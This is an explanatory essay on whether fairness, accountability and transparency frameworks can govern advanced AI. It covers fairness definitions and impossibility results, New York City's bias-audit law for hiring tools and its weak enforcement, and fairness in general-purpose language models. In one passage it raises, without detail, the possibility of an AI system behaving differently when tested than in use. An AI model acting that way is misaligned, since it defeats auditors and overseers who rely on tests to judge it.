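# Can fairness, accountability and transparency frameworks govern advanced AI?

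## What the fairness, accountability and transparency agenda is, and what it assumes

The fairness, accountability and transparency agenda is a programme of research and policy on automated decisions about people. It took shape in the 2010s, when banks, employers, courts and police forces were adopting automated decision systems, which score, rank or classify people for one defined decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant on bail. It can be called the FAccT agenda for short, after its main academic meeting, the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Legislators and companies have since adopted several of its tools. People now disagree about whether those tools can also govern AI systems that do thousands of different jobs, or that work for hours with little supervision.

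### From a workshop to a field

Research on discriminatory algorithms predates the name "fairness, accountability and transparency" by a few years. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of 1,570 papers, dates its start to around 2009 and describes a slow beginning. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), an attendee of the first workshop recalled leaving a job in 2011 to study such questions, when hardly anyone seemed to be thinking about them.

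Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held that workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, during the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, listed commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas of concern. It also drew on a White House report from the same year, which had warned that decisions informed by big data could discriminate unintentionally and that opaque algorithms threatened people's autonomy. In response to these concerns, the organisers asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, how to build classifiers that people can interpret, and how an outsider can test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

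More workshops followed, and in February 2018 the organisers held a stand-alone conference at New York University's law school. They announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and expected more than 450 people (FAccT, 2018). The conference was first called FAT*. The ACM was its partner by January 2019, and the organisers adopted the present name, FAccT, a year later.

The papers from that first conference illustrate the kinds of systems that prompted the field. One of the two best-paper winners was a case study of risk prediction at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The other calculated how much accuracy a yes-or-no classifier loses when its designers require it to be fair. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* examined commercial software that infers gender from a face, and reported that its accuracy differed between groups.

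Credit scoring is the clearest example of what troubled these researchers. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that maximises a bank's profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying credit to minority neighbourhoods. Such a model can be highly accurate on average, so an engineer who checked only its overall error rate would find nothing wrong.

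### Three values and five tools

Fairness, in most of this literature, means the absence of unjustified differences between groups in what a system does to them. Researchers have written many formal definitions, and Ferrara singles out two early ones. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who would in fact repay the loan (or do the job well), and A for the person's group. Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

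P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict when the groups differ in their true outcomes. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, against 30 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, but it fails statistical parity. More generally, under equalized odds both groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, so a group in which a share p would repay has an approval rate of tp + f(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, their approval rates can match only when t = f, which means the model approves people who would default at the same rate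 as people who would repay. Somebody therefore has to make a moral and legal choice about which equality matters. A similar conflict between definitions lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used.

Accountability means an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a system does and fix any problems it causes. Transparency covers both explaining how a system reached a particular output and disclosing how its makers built and tested it.

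Five tools put these values into practice. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between demographic groups. An explanation requirement is a duty to tell affected people, or those who oversee the system, how it reached its output. Documentation is a published account of a system's data, tests, intended uses and limits. An ethics review board examines projects or products for ethical problems, and its decisions may be advisory or binding. Human oversight gives a person the task of monitoring the system and the authority to overrule it or switch it off.

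### What the field has studied

*Four Years of FAccT*, by Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), is the most thorough look at the field's early output. They coded all 224 papers and extended abstracts from the 2018 to 2021 conferences by topic, method and dataset. They also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied.

Fairness was the most common topic, covered by 69% of the papers, against 26% each for transparency and accountability and 17% for long-term impact (a paper could count under several headings). Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few with whether the procedure was fair. The accountability papers focused on self-governance. They mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it. When a company applies such a tool to itself,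 the tool's effectiveness is limited by the company's reasons for using it.

The papers also used a narrow range of data. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income, 13 used COMPAS records and 8 used German Credit. Each of these datasets is a table with one row per person and one outcome to predict.

The coding of papers is stronger evidence than the survey. The survey's respondents were self-selected and the response rate was 6.5%, so its results can't be generalized to the community. None of the 54 respondents who described their politics called themselves conservative or libertarian. The study is also dated, since its counts stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

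The field has since grown and widened. FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 papers. Of the accepted papers, 115 (about 35%) focused mainly on evaluations and 30 (9%) on law and policy. Laufer and colleagues had coded 9.9% of the earlier papers as law. The two percentages for law are not strictly comparable because authors now pick their own category, but there is no sign in these figures that law has become central to the field.

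The subject matter has changed more. FAccT's 2027 call for papers lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), value alignment (making a system act on human intentions and values) and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". Sociotechnical approaches treat a system's effects as the joint product of the technology and the people and institutions around it. The call also rules out work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". How much research on future dangers this excludes will depend on the reviewers.

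Members disagree about what the conference is for. For *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) ran an online poll in which 128 people voted on 59 statements, most of them written by participants. The voters wanted an open and welcoming community and recognised its tilt towards the United States and the West. They split over corporate funding and over what practical impact the conference should have. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, so this sample too may be unrepresentative.

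AI safety is still largely separate from AI ethics, the field to which most FAccT work belongs, even though safety topics now have a wider audience. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If the fields were the same size and researchers chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

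The size of that gap depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) rechecked 4,317 of the same papers under a stricter definition. Its classification agreed with the earlier one on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. Most of the remaining safety papers concerned reliability, such as a model's robustness to unusual inputs, or general machine learning. So the ethics researchers do work apart from a large body of technical research, but much of that research has little to do with dangerous AI. The two fields may also be closer in substance than the co-authorship figures imply. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that researchers in both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, though ethics research starts from present injustice and safety research from anticipated capabilities.

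### What the tools take for granted

The five tools differ considerably, but they tend to share assumptions about what they govern. The assumptions listed below are inferred from how the tools work, and the field has not adopted them as a doctrine.

1. The system has a defined task. An auditor of a hiring tool can compare how often it recommends men and women for interview because recommending people for interview is all it does. Without a fixed task there is no single rate to compare, and no complete list of uses to document.

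2. Its use ends in an identifiable decision about an identifiable person. That person can ask for an explanation or lodge an appeal, and the auditor can enter the person as one row in a table.

3. Auditors can sort the affected people into groups and measure each group. This takes data on race, sex or age, and enough people. If the true approval rate is 50%, a sample of 2,000 people will usually land within about 2 percentage points of it, while a sample of 20 can easily miss by 20.

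4. Some person or organisation can change the system or stop it. An audit that finds bias achieves nothing if nobody can act on it, and the same goes for a review board's objection or an overseer's alarm.

5. The system behaves the same when somebody tests it as it does in use. A conventional credit model gives an application the same score whether a loan officer or an auditor submits it.

In their announcement, the 2014 workshop's organisers asked whether a classifier would remain accurate once the signal it relied on became public, since applicants might then adjust their behaviour to suit it. Their questions covered people adapting to a model, but not a model adapting to its examiner.

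The belief that somebody can answer for the system and stop it is common well beyond FAccT. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a preprint, examines the European Union's AI Act, Singapore's governance framework for AI agents and several industry schemes, and finds that all of them assume that good design can achieve meaningful human accountability. None specifies when that would stop being true, so the preprint offers a formal criterion and an impossibility theorem. The theorem's usefulness depends on how closely its definition of accountability matches what courts and regulators mean by the word, but the observation about the frameworks does not depend on the theorem.

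Many FAccT scholars dispute some of these assumptions. Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues complained that papers tend to make incremental improvements to a technology without asking whether it should be used in a given setting, that technical definitions of fairness are much narrower than fairness in law and policy, and that authors give too little attention to their mathematical assumptions.

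Ferrara criticises the audit method in more detail. Standard audits compute a single number for each group and compare it with a fixed threshold. When the groups are small (older women of one ethnic minority, say), the audit often reports a disparity that is only noise. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify cases with too little data to reach a conclusion. He also rejects treating people as unconnected rows of data. A route-planning service can deprive a neighbourhood's shops of passing customers without making a decision about any shopkeeper, and a bias audit of the service's users would miss that harm.

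Before advanced AI, researchers in the field had already found several of the weak points in ordinary systems for scoring and ranking. But they had not had to deal with a system for which most of the assumptions fail together.

### General-purpose models, frontier systems and AI agents

A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks that its developer did not specify in advance. For example, Dudy and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to sort their participants' statements into themes, a task Anthropic did not need to plan for. Such a model has no single group of applicants whose outcomes an auditor could compare. Recruiters, teachers and novelists may all use it, and fair treatment means something different in each case.

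Fairness researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, but a general-purpose model is used in many contexts. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for the model itself, and that rules should instead prescribe processes, with separate duties for the provider who makes a system available and the deployer who puts it to a particular use. This approach keeps fairness as a value without assuming that the model has a single defined task, but following a process does not guarantee a fair result.

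A frontier system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the most capable level of its time, so which systems qualify changes. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a frontier system and GPT-5.2 no longer is. Frontier systems raise a question that lending software never did, which is what the system could do if someone misused it or no one controlled it. Comparing approval rates between groups does not answer that question, and the people at risk may never have used the system or applied for anything.

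An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction at each step. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, can take a report of a software fault, read the program's files, change them, run the tests and try again if they fail. An agent like this makes a long series of small decisions, most of which no person looks at, instead of a single identifiable one. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the unpredictable ways agents chain external tools together. It concludes that governance has to operate while the agent is running, whereas existing frameworks are largely static.

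Part of the problem is that governance frameworks take years to negotiate, whereas agents came into commercial use in about eighteen months. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares the publication dates of frameworks with the arrival of agents and finds that every framework imposing binding obligations was complete before agents emerged or as they were emerging. The only frameworks it finds that cover agents directly are those written specifically for them and a risk atlas from IBM. The dates alone don't show that older frameworks fail to apply to agents, because a broadly worded law can cover a technology that its drafters never saw. *AGENTSAFE* and the Eticas taxonomy also propose their own frameworks, which may bias their assessments of existing ones. Still, there is little doubt that agents arrived quickly and that few rules have been written for them.

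The Eticas taxonomy leaves regulators three options: amend existing frameworks, issue guidance on interpreting them, or write new ones. The wider debate about the FAccT agenda divides along similar lines. Some think the agenda is enough, because companies and public bodies still use AI for particular purposes, and regulators can require audits, explanations and human oversight for each use. Others would extend it, keeping its concern for the people a system affects and adding tests for dangerous capabilities, outside access to developers' non-public information, and controls that work while an agent is acting. A third group would replace it for the most capable systems, because they think tools made for single-task software with a human in charge cannot govern systems that do many tasks without one.

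## How bias audits work, and how a law that requires them has performed

Hiring software is a good example of how bias audits work because New York City specifies exactly how to do one. The city began enforcing its audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Since then, researchers have collected the audits that employers published, and state auditors have examined how the city handled the law, so there is now evidence about both the method and how employers respond when a law requires it.

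### The steps of an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so employers find and hire their own.

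The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. Several employers who use the same tool may pool their records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that its only requirement for test data is a public description of where they came from.

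Next the auditor groups the candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, using the categories American employers already use to report their workforce to the federal government. The agency forbids auditors to guess a missing race or sex. The auditor leaves candidates who didn't state theirs out of the calculation and reports only how many there were.

For each group the auditor then calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and the impact ratio for women is

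0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Finally, the employer posts a summary on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the number of people in each group, the rates, the impact ratios and the source of the data. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

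### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

An impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, a convention from the federal guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the software would have had to advance 80 women to reach a ratio of 0.80.

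The rule has less legal force than its name implies. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may defend its selection method by showing that it is relevant to the job, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination case.

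New York's law doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. In one worked example in the city's regulations, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The regulations don't require that employer to change the tool or stop using it. Guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply.

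A fixed threshold would also be unreliable for small groups, as Ferrara warned. Another of the city's examples covers 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 are Native American women. The tool selects seven of these women, and their ratio is 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

To avoid misleading numbers, the city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, the smallest groups, often Indigenous people, may not be assessed at all.

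### Why measures of fairness conflict

The impact ratio measures how far a tool departs from statistical parity. It does not account for whether the people selected could do the job. Other measures compare predictions with what later happened, but they also conflict with one another. The best-known dispute over this conflict concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for rating how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

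In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. She found that both claims were correct and showed that they were connected.

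Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate: the share of those who don't reoffend who were rated high risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate: the share of those who reoffend who were rated low risk.

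They are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR)pN of them as high risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct high-risk ratings gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

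Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rated high risk, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk, but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

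In both groups, 80% of the people rated high-risk reoffend, and the tool gives a high-risk rating to 80% of those who reoffend. But people who would never reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B.

Suppose the tool's designers want to match group B by lowering group A's false-positive rate to 5%, which allows only 25 mistaken high-risk ratings in group A. If the tool still catches 400 reoffenders there, its PPV rises to 400/425, or about 94%, and a high-risk rating no longer means the same thing in the two groups. If the designers instead keep the PPV at 80%, the tool can make only 100 correct high-risk ratings in group A. It then misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders, and the share it misses is no longer equal in the two groups.

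*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that output probabilities instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% turn out positive (here, reoffend), and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

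A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of the people who turn out negative and y the average score of those who turn out positive. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If p differs between the groups, a single x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that approximately meeting all three conditions requires being close to one of the two exceptions, so the conflict remains even if an auditor tolerates small differences.

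### What the incompatibility results leave open

These results apply to any method of prediction, including the judgment of a parole board, so they are not a reason to prefer people to software. They also don't show that fairness is impossible or meaningless. Somebody has to choose between the measures, as with statistical parity and equalized odds, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend a choice.

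The identity makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it doesn't justify an imbalance of any particular size, so it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal false-negative rates, those base rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of nearly two, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

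The effect of unequal error rates depends on how officials use the ratings. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty than low-risk ones. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds ten months, the 15-point gap in the example above gives non-reoffenders in group A penalties that are 1.5 months longer, on average, than those in group B. But where courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, a false positive may benefit the defendant.

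A more basic problem is that both sides treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) notes that crime data often record arrests, not crimes. If police watch one group more closely, more of its members will appear to reoffend, and every figure in Chouldechova's identity will be wrong. Hiring data have a similar problem, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes, but it therefore can't distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one applied to groups with different qualifications.

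Averages can also mislead. Buyl and De Bie give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, an impact ratio of about 0.80. Yet women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments they examine. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. An auditor could reasonably report either the overall rates, which were higher for men, or the departmental rates, which were mostly higher for women.

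Equal selection rates may also hide discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. A tool can select men and women at equal rates, and lighter- and darker-skinned people at equal rates, while selecting few darker-skinned women. New York partly addresses this by requiring audits to examine combined categories of race and sex. It doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, and each characteristic they added would divide the sample into smaller groups.

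### What employers did when the law took effect

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the law five months into enforcement. They describe the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and asked 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

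They found 18 audit reports, from 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates, from 3%. The rates were similar among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer that uses no hiring software has nothing to publish, and the students couldn't tell whether an employer sent its notices by email. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

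The more serious obstacle is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's regulations, software "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score the same weight as an interview is normally not covered, but would be if it gave the score slightly more weight. Two firms using identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders can't see the weights. Of the 26 firms that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

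Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't infer anything from a missing audit. Researchers can measure how often employers visibly comply, but not how often they violate the law, because nobody knows how many employers it covers.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal investigator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and the federal government does not protect employers who disclose one. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine for withholding an audit at $547,500 a year, which may be far less than the cost of a lawsuit.

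Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the sample fell below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The interviews are anecdotal, and the auditors had a commercial interest in the law. Still, their account is plausible because companies have an incentive to withhold unfavorable audits, so the published ratios cannot be assumed to be typical of the software in use.

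### Failures of measurement

A larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues contains every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two studies counted different things. A full audit under the city's rules can include 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and these were spread randomly across full audits, about half of the audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Neither figure is the share of hiring tools that discriminate.

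Missing data are a bigger problem than the choice of what to count. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was unknown, and in several, these candidates far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for a ratio of 0.90. If it also rejected 50 women who didn't state their sex, the true rate for women would be 90 of 250 and the true ratio 0.72.

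Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing demographic data probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the others demographically, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

Another weakness is that audits of tools that produce scores compare the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 4/16, or 0.25. The audit would be lawful and correctly calculated, but it wouldn't show the disparity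 in interviews.

Pooling employers' data can hide a problem in much the same way. If one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another advances 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, their combined ratio is 1.00. Separately, each has a ratio of 0.60. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer whose website it was on.

Test data, which 16% of the reports used, could be even worse. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit whose scores came from a random-number function. Such scores can't be used to judge how a tool treats real candidates. Even this may not break the city's rules, because they set no standard for test data.

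### Failures of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

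According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. These were only possible breaches, so 17 companies didn't necessarily break the law, and the Comptroller has no power to rule that any did. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their numbers match the law firm's.

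All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of firms that had already published an audit, so the comparison measures only how well the city checked employers that had made some effort. It doesn't estimate how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those others, but it received few. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right agency, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, rejected applicants would seldom know they had grounds to complain, because an employer who ignores the law also doesn't tell candidates that software assessed them.

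Sources disagree about whether the city could have enforced the law more actively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the city rarely attempted it. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without first receiving a complaint, which favours the Comptroller's reading. However, it gives the agency no explicit right to inspect an employer's software.

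In its reply, the city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. The city's refusals are a reason for some caution about that forecast, because employers who publish nothing are the hardest to detect.

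### How much New York's record counts against auditing

Supporters of audits can reply that a weakly enforced law is poor evidence against auditing. New York set no pass mark, rarely checked the results and let employers decide whether the law covered them. If few employers published useful audits, the law's design and weak enforcement may be the reason, rather than auditing itself.

The reply is persuasive about the missing audits. Gerchick and colleagues, among the law's sharpest critics, recommend strengthening audits rather than abandoning them. They would keep all audits in one public archive, impose visible penalties, and require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. That would remove most of the discretion that makes violations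 undetectable, and it requires no advance in the science of fairness.

Enforcement alone wouldn't fix the measurements, because an employer can obey every rule and still publish a ratio calculated at the wrong cut-off from other companies' data. Better rules could correct much of this by requiring each employer to use its real thresholds and report honestly how much missing data could change the result. Adding a pass mark would give the audits consequences, but it would also give employers and their auditors a reason to search for data that produce a passing result. Air pollution regulators have already faced this problem. Wright and colleagues cite research that found fabricated readings from both companies and third-party auditors.

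Some limits of bias audits would remain after any reform. Ratios for small groups will be noisy, some applicants will prefer not to state their race, and a regulator who chooses one measure of fairness will have to accept inequality on another.

New York's experience is equally poor evidence that audits work. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for its New York jobs, which suggests the law made at least some firms reconsider using such software. Whether the change helped applicants is unknown, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who took over.

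## Testing general-purpose models for fairness

An employer that once bought specialised hiring software can now give the same work to a large language model, a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of text. The same model may also draft contracts, tutor children and answer medical questions. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio for its hiring decisions, but that ratio does not measure the model's fairness in its other uses.

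### Fairness without a fixed task

The standard measures of group fairness rely on counting labels, such as "good credit risk". Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024) point out in *Fairness in Large Language Models* that a language model often produces no such label. If someone asks it for a reference letter, it returns several paragraphs about one person.

Chu and colleagues suggest looking instead at associations inside the model, such as whether its numerical representation of "doctor" is closer to words for men than to words for women. These associations are easy to calculate, but they do not reliably predict who gets a job or a loan. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no correlation that held across settings between internal measures and bias in the models' applications.

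### The argument of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main technical definitions of fairness and concludes that none can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses.

By the simplest definition, a model is fair if its data excludes race, sex and all other sensitive attributes. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of borrowers, but removing gender from the billions of sentences used to train a language model would make many of them false or meaningless. Deleting explicit mentions also wouldn't be enough, because language models can infer personal characteristics from what people write online.

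Group fairness requires a defined population as well as a defined decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. In a town where half the men and half the women earn that much, the rule satisfies statistical parity. In a town where 60% of men and 40% of women do, the same rule has an impact ratio of 0.67. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no model can be fair on every population it might be used on, except a trivial one, such as a model that approves everybody. The makers of a bail tool can adjust it for one county, but the developer of a language model can't do the same because the model is used on many populations.

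Another approach, called fair representations, converts each person's record into a form that hides the sensitive attribute but keeps as much other information as possible. But different uses need different information. A lender shouldn't consider an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. If developers removed every attribute that is sensitive in some context, the model would be of little use in any, but if they kept those attributes, an applicant's sex could still affect the lender's decision.

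The last premise is that fairness does not compose, so a system made of fair parts can be unfair. For example, an employer might use one model to screen résumés and another to score written answers from the applicants who pass.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the résumé screen | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Then pass the written answers | 400 (50% of 800) | 289 (42.5% of 680) | 0.85 |
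| Whole process | 20% | 14.45% | 0.72 |

A process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each step passes it. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each step, so two steps with ratios of 0.85 give an overall ratio of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which is below 0.8.

Tools that each select men and women at equal rates can still produce unequal results when used together. Suppose two tools assess the same 100 men and 100 women, and each approves 50 men and 50 women. If they approve the same 50 men but completely different women, an employer that requires approval from both tools will interview 50 men and no women. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but testing each tool separately would not reveal it. This matters for language models because employers may use them at several points in one hiring process. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), for example, examined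 hiring systems in which models both summarise applications and rank applicants.

### Impossible or intractable

Anthis and colleagues don't prove a theorem like those of Chouldechova and Kleinberg, though their title suggests one, and they acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically. They rely on other researchers' formal results about populations and composition, and on their own judgment of what developers can achieve with current methods. They accept that someone might devise a definition of fairness that suits general-purpose models, and they leave open how close a real model could come to satisfying the existing definitions.

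"Intractable", a word they also use, is therefore more accurate than "impossible", and the difference matters because intractable problems sometimes become easier. Developers may learn to make a model disregard sex when it assesses a loan application and consider it when it discusses a pregnancy. But fairness will still depend on context, because nobody can determine whether a model satisfies statistical parity without specifying a decision and a population.

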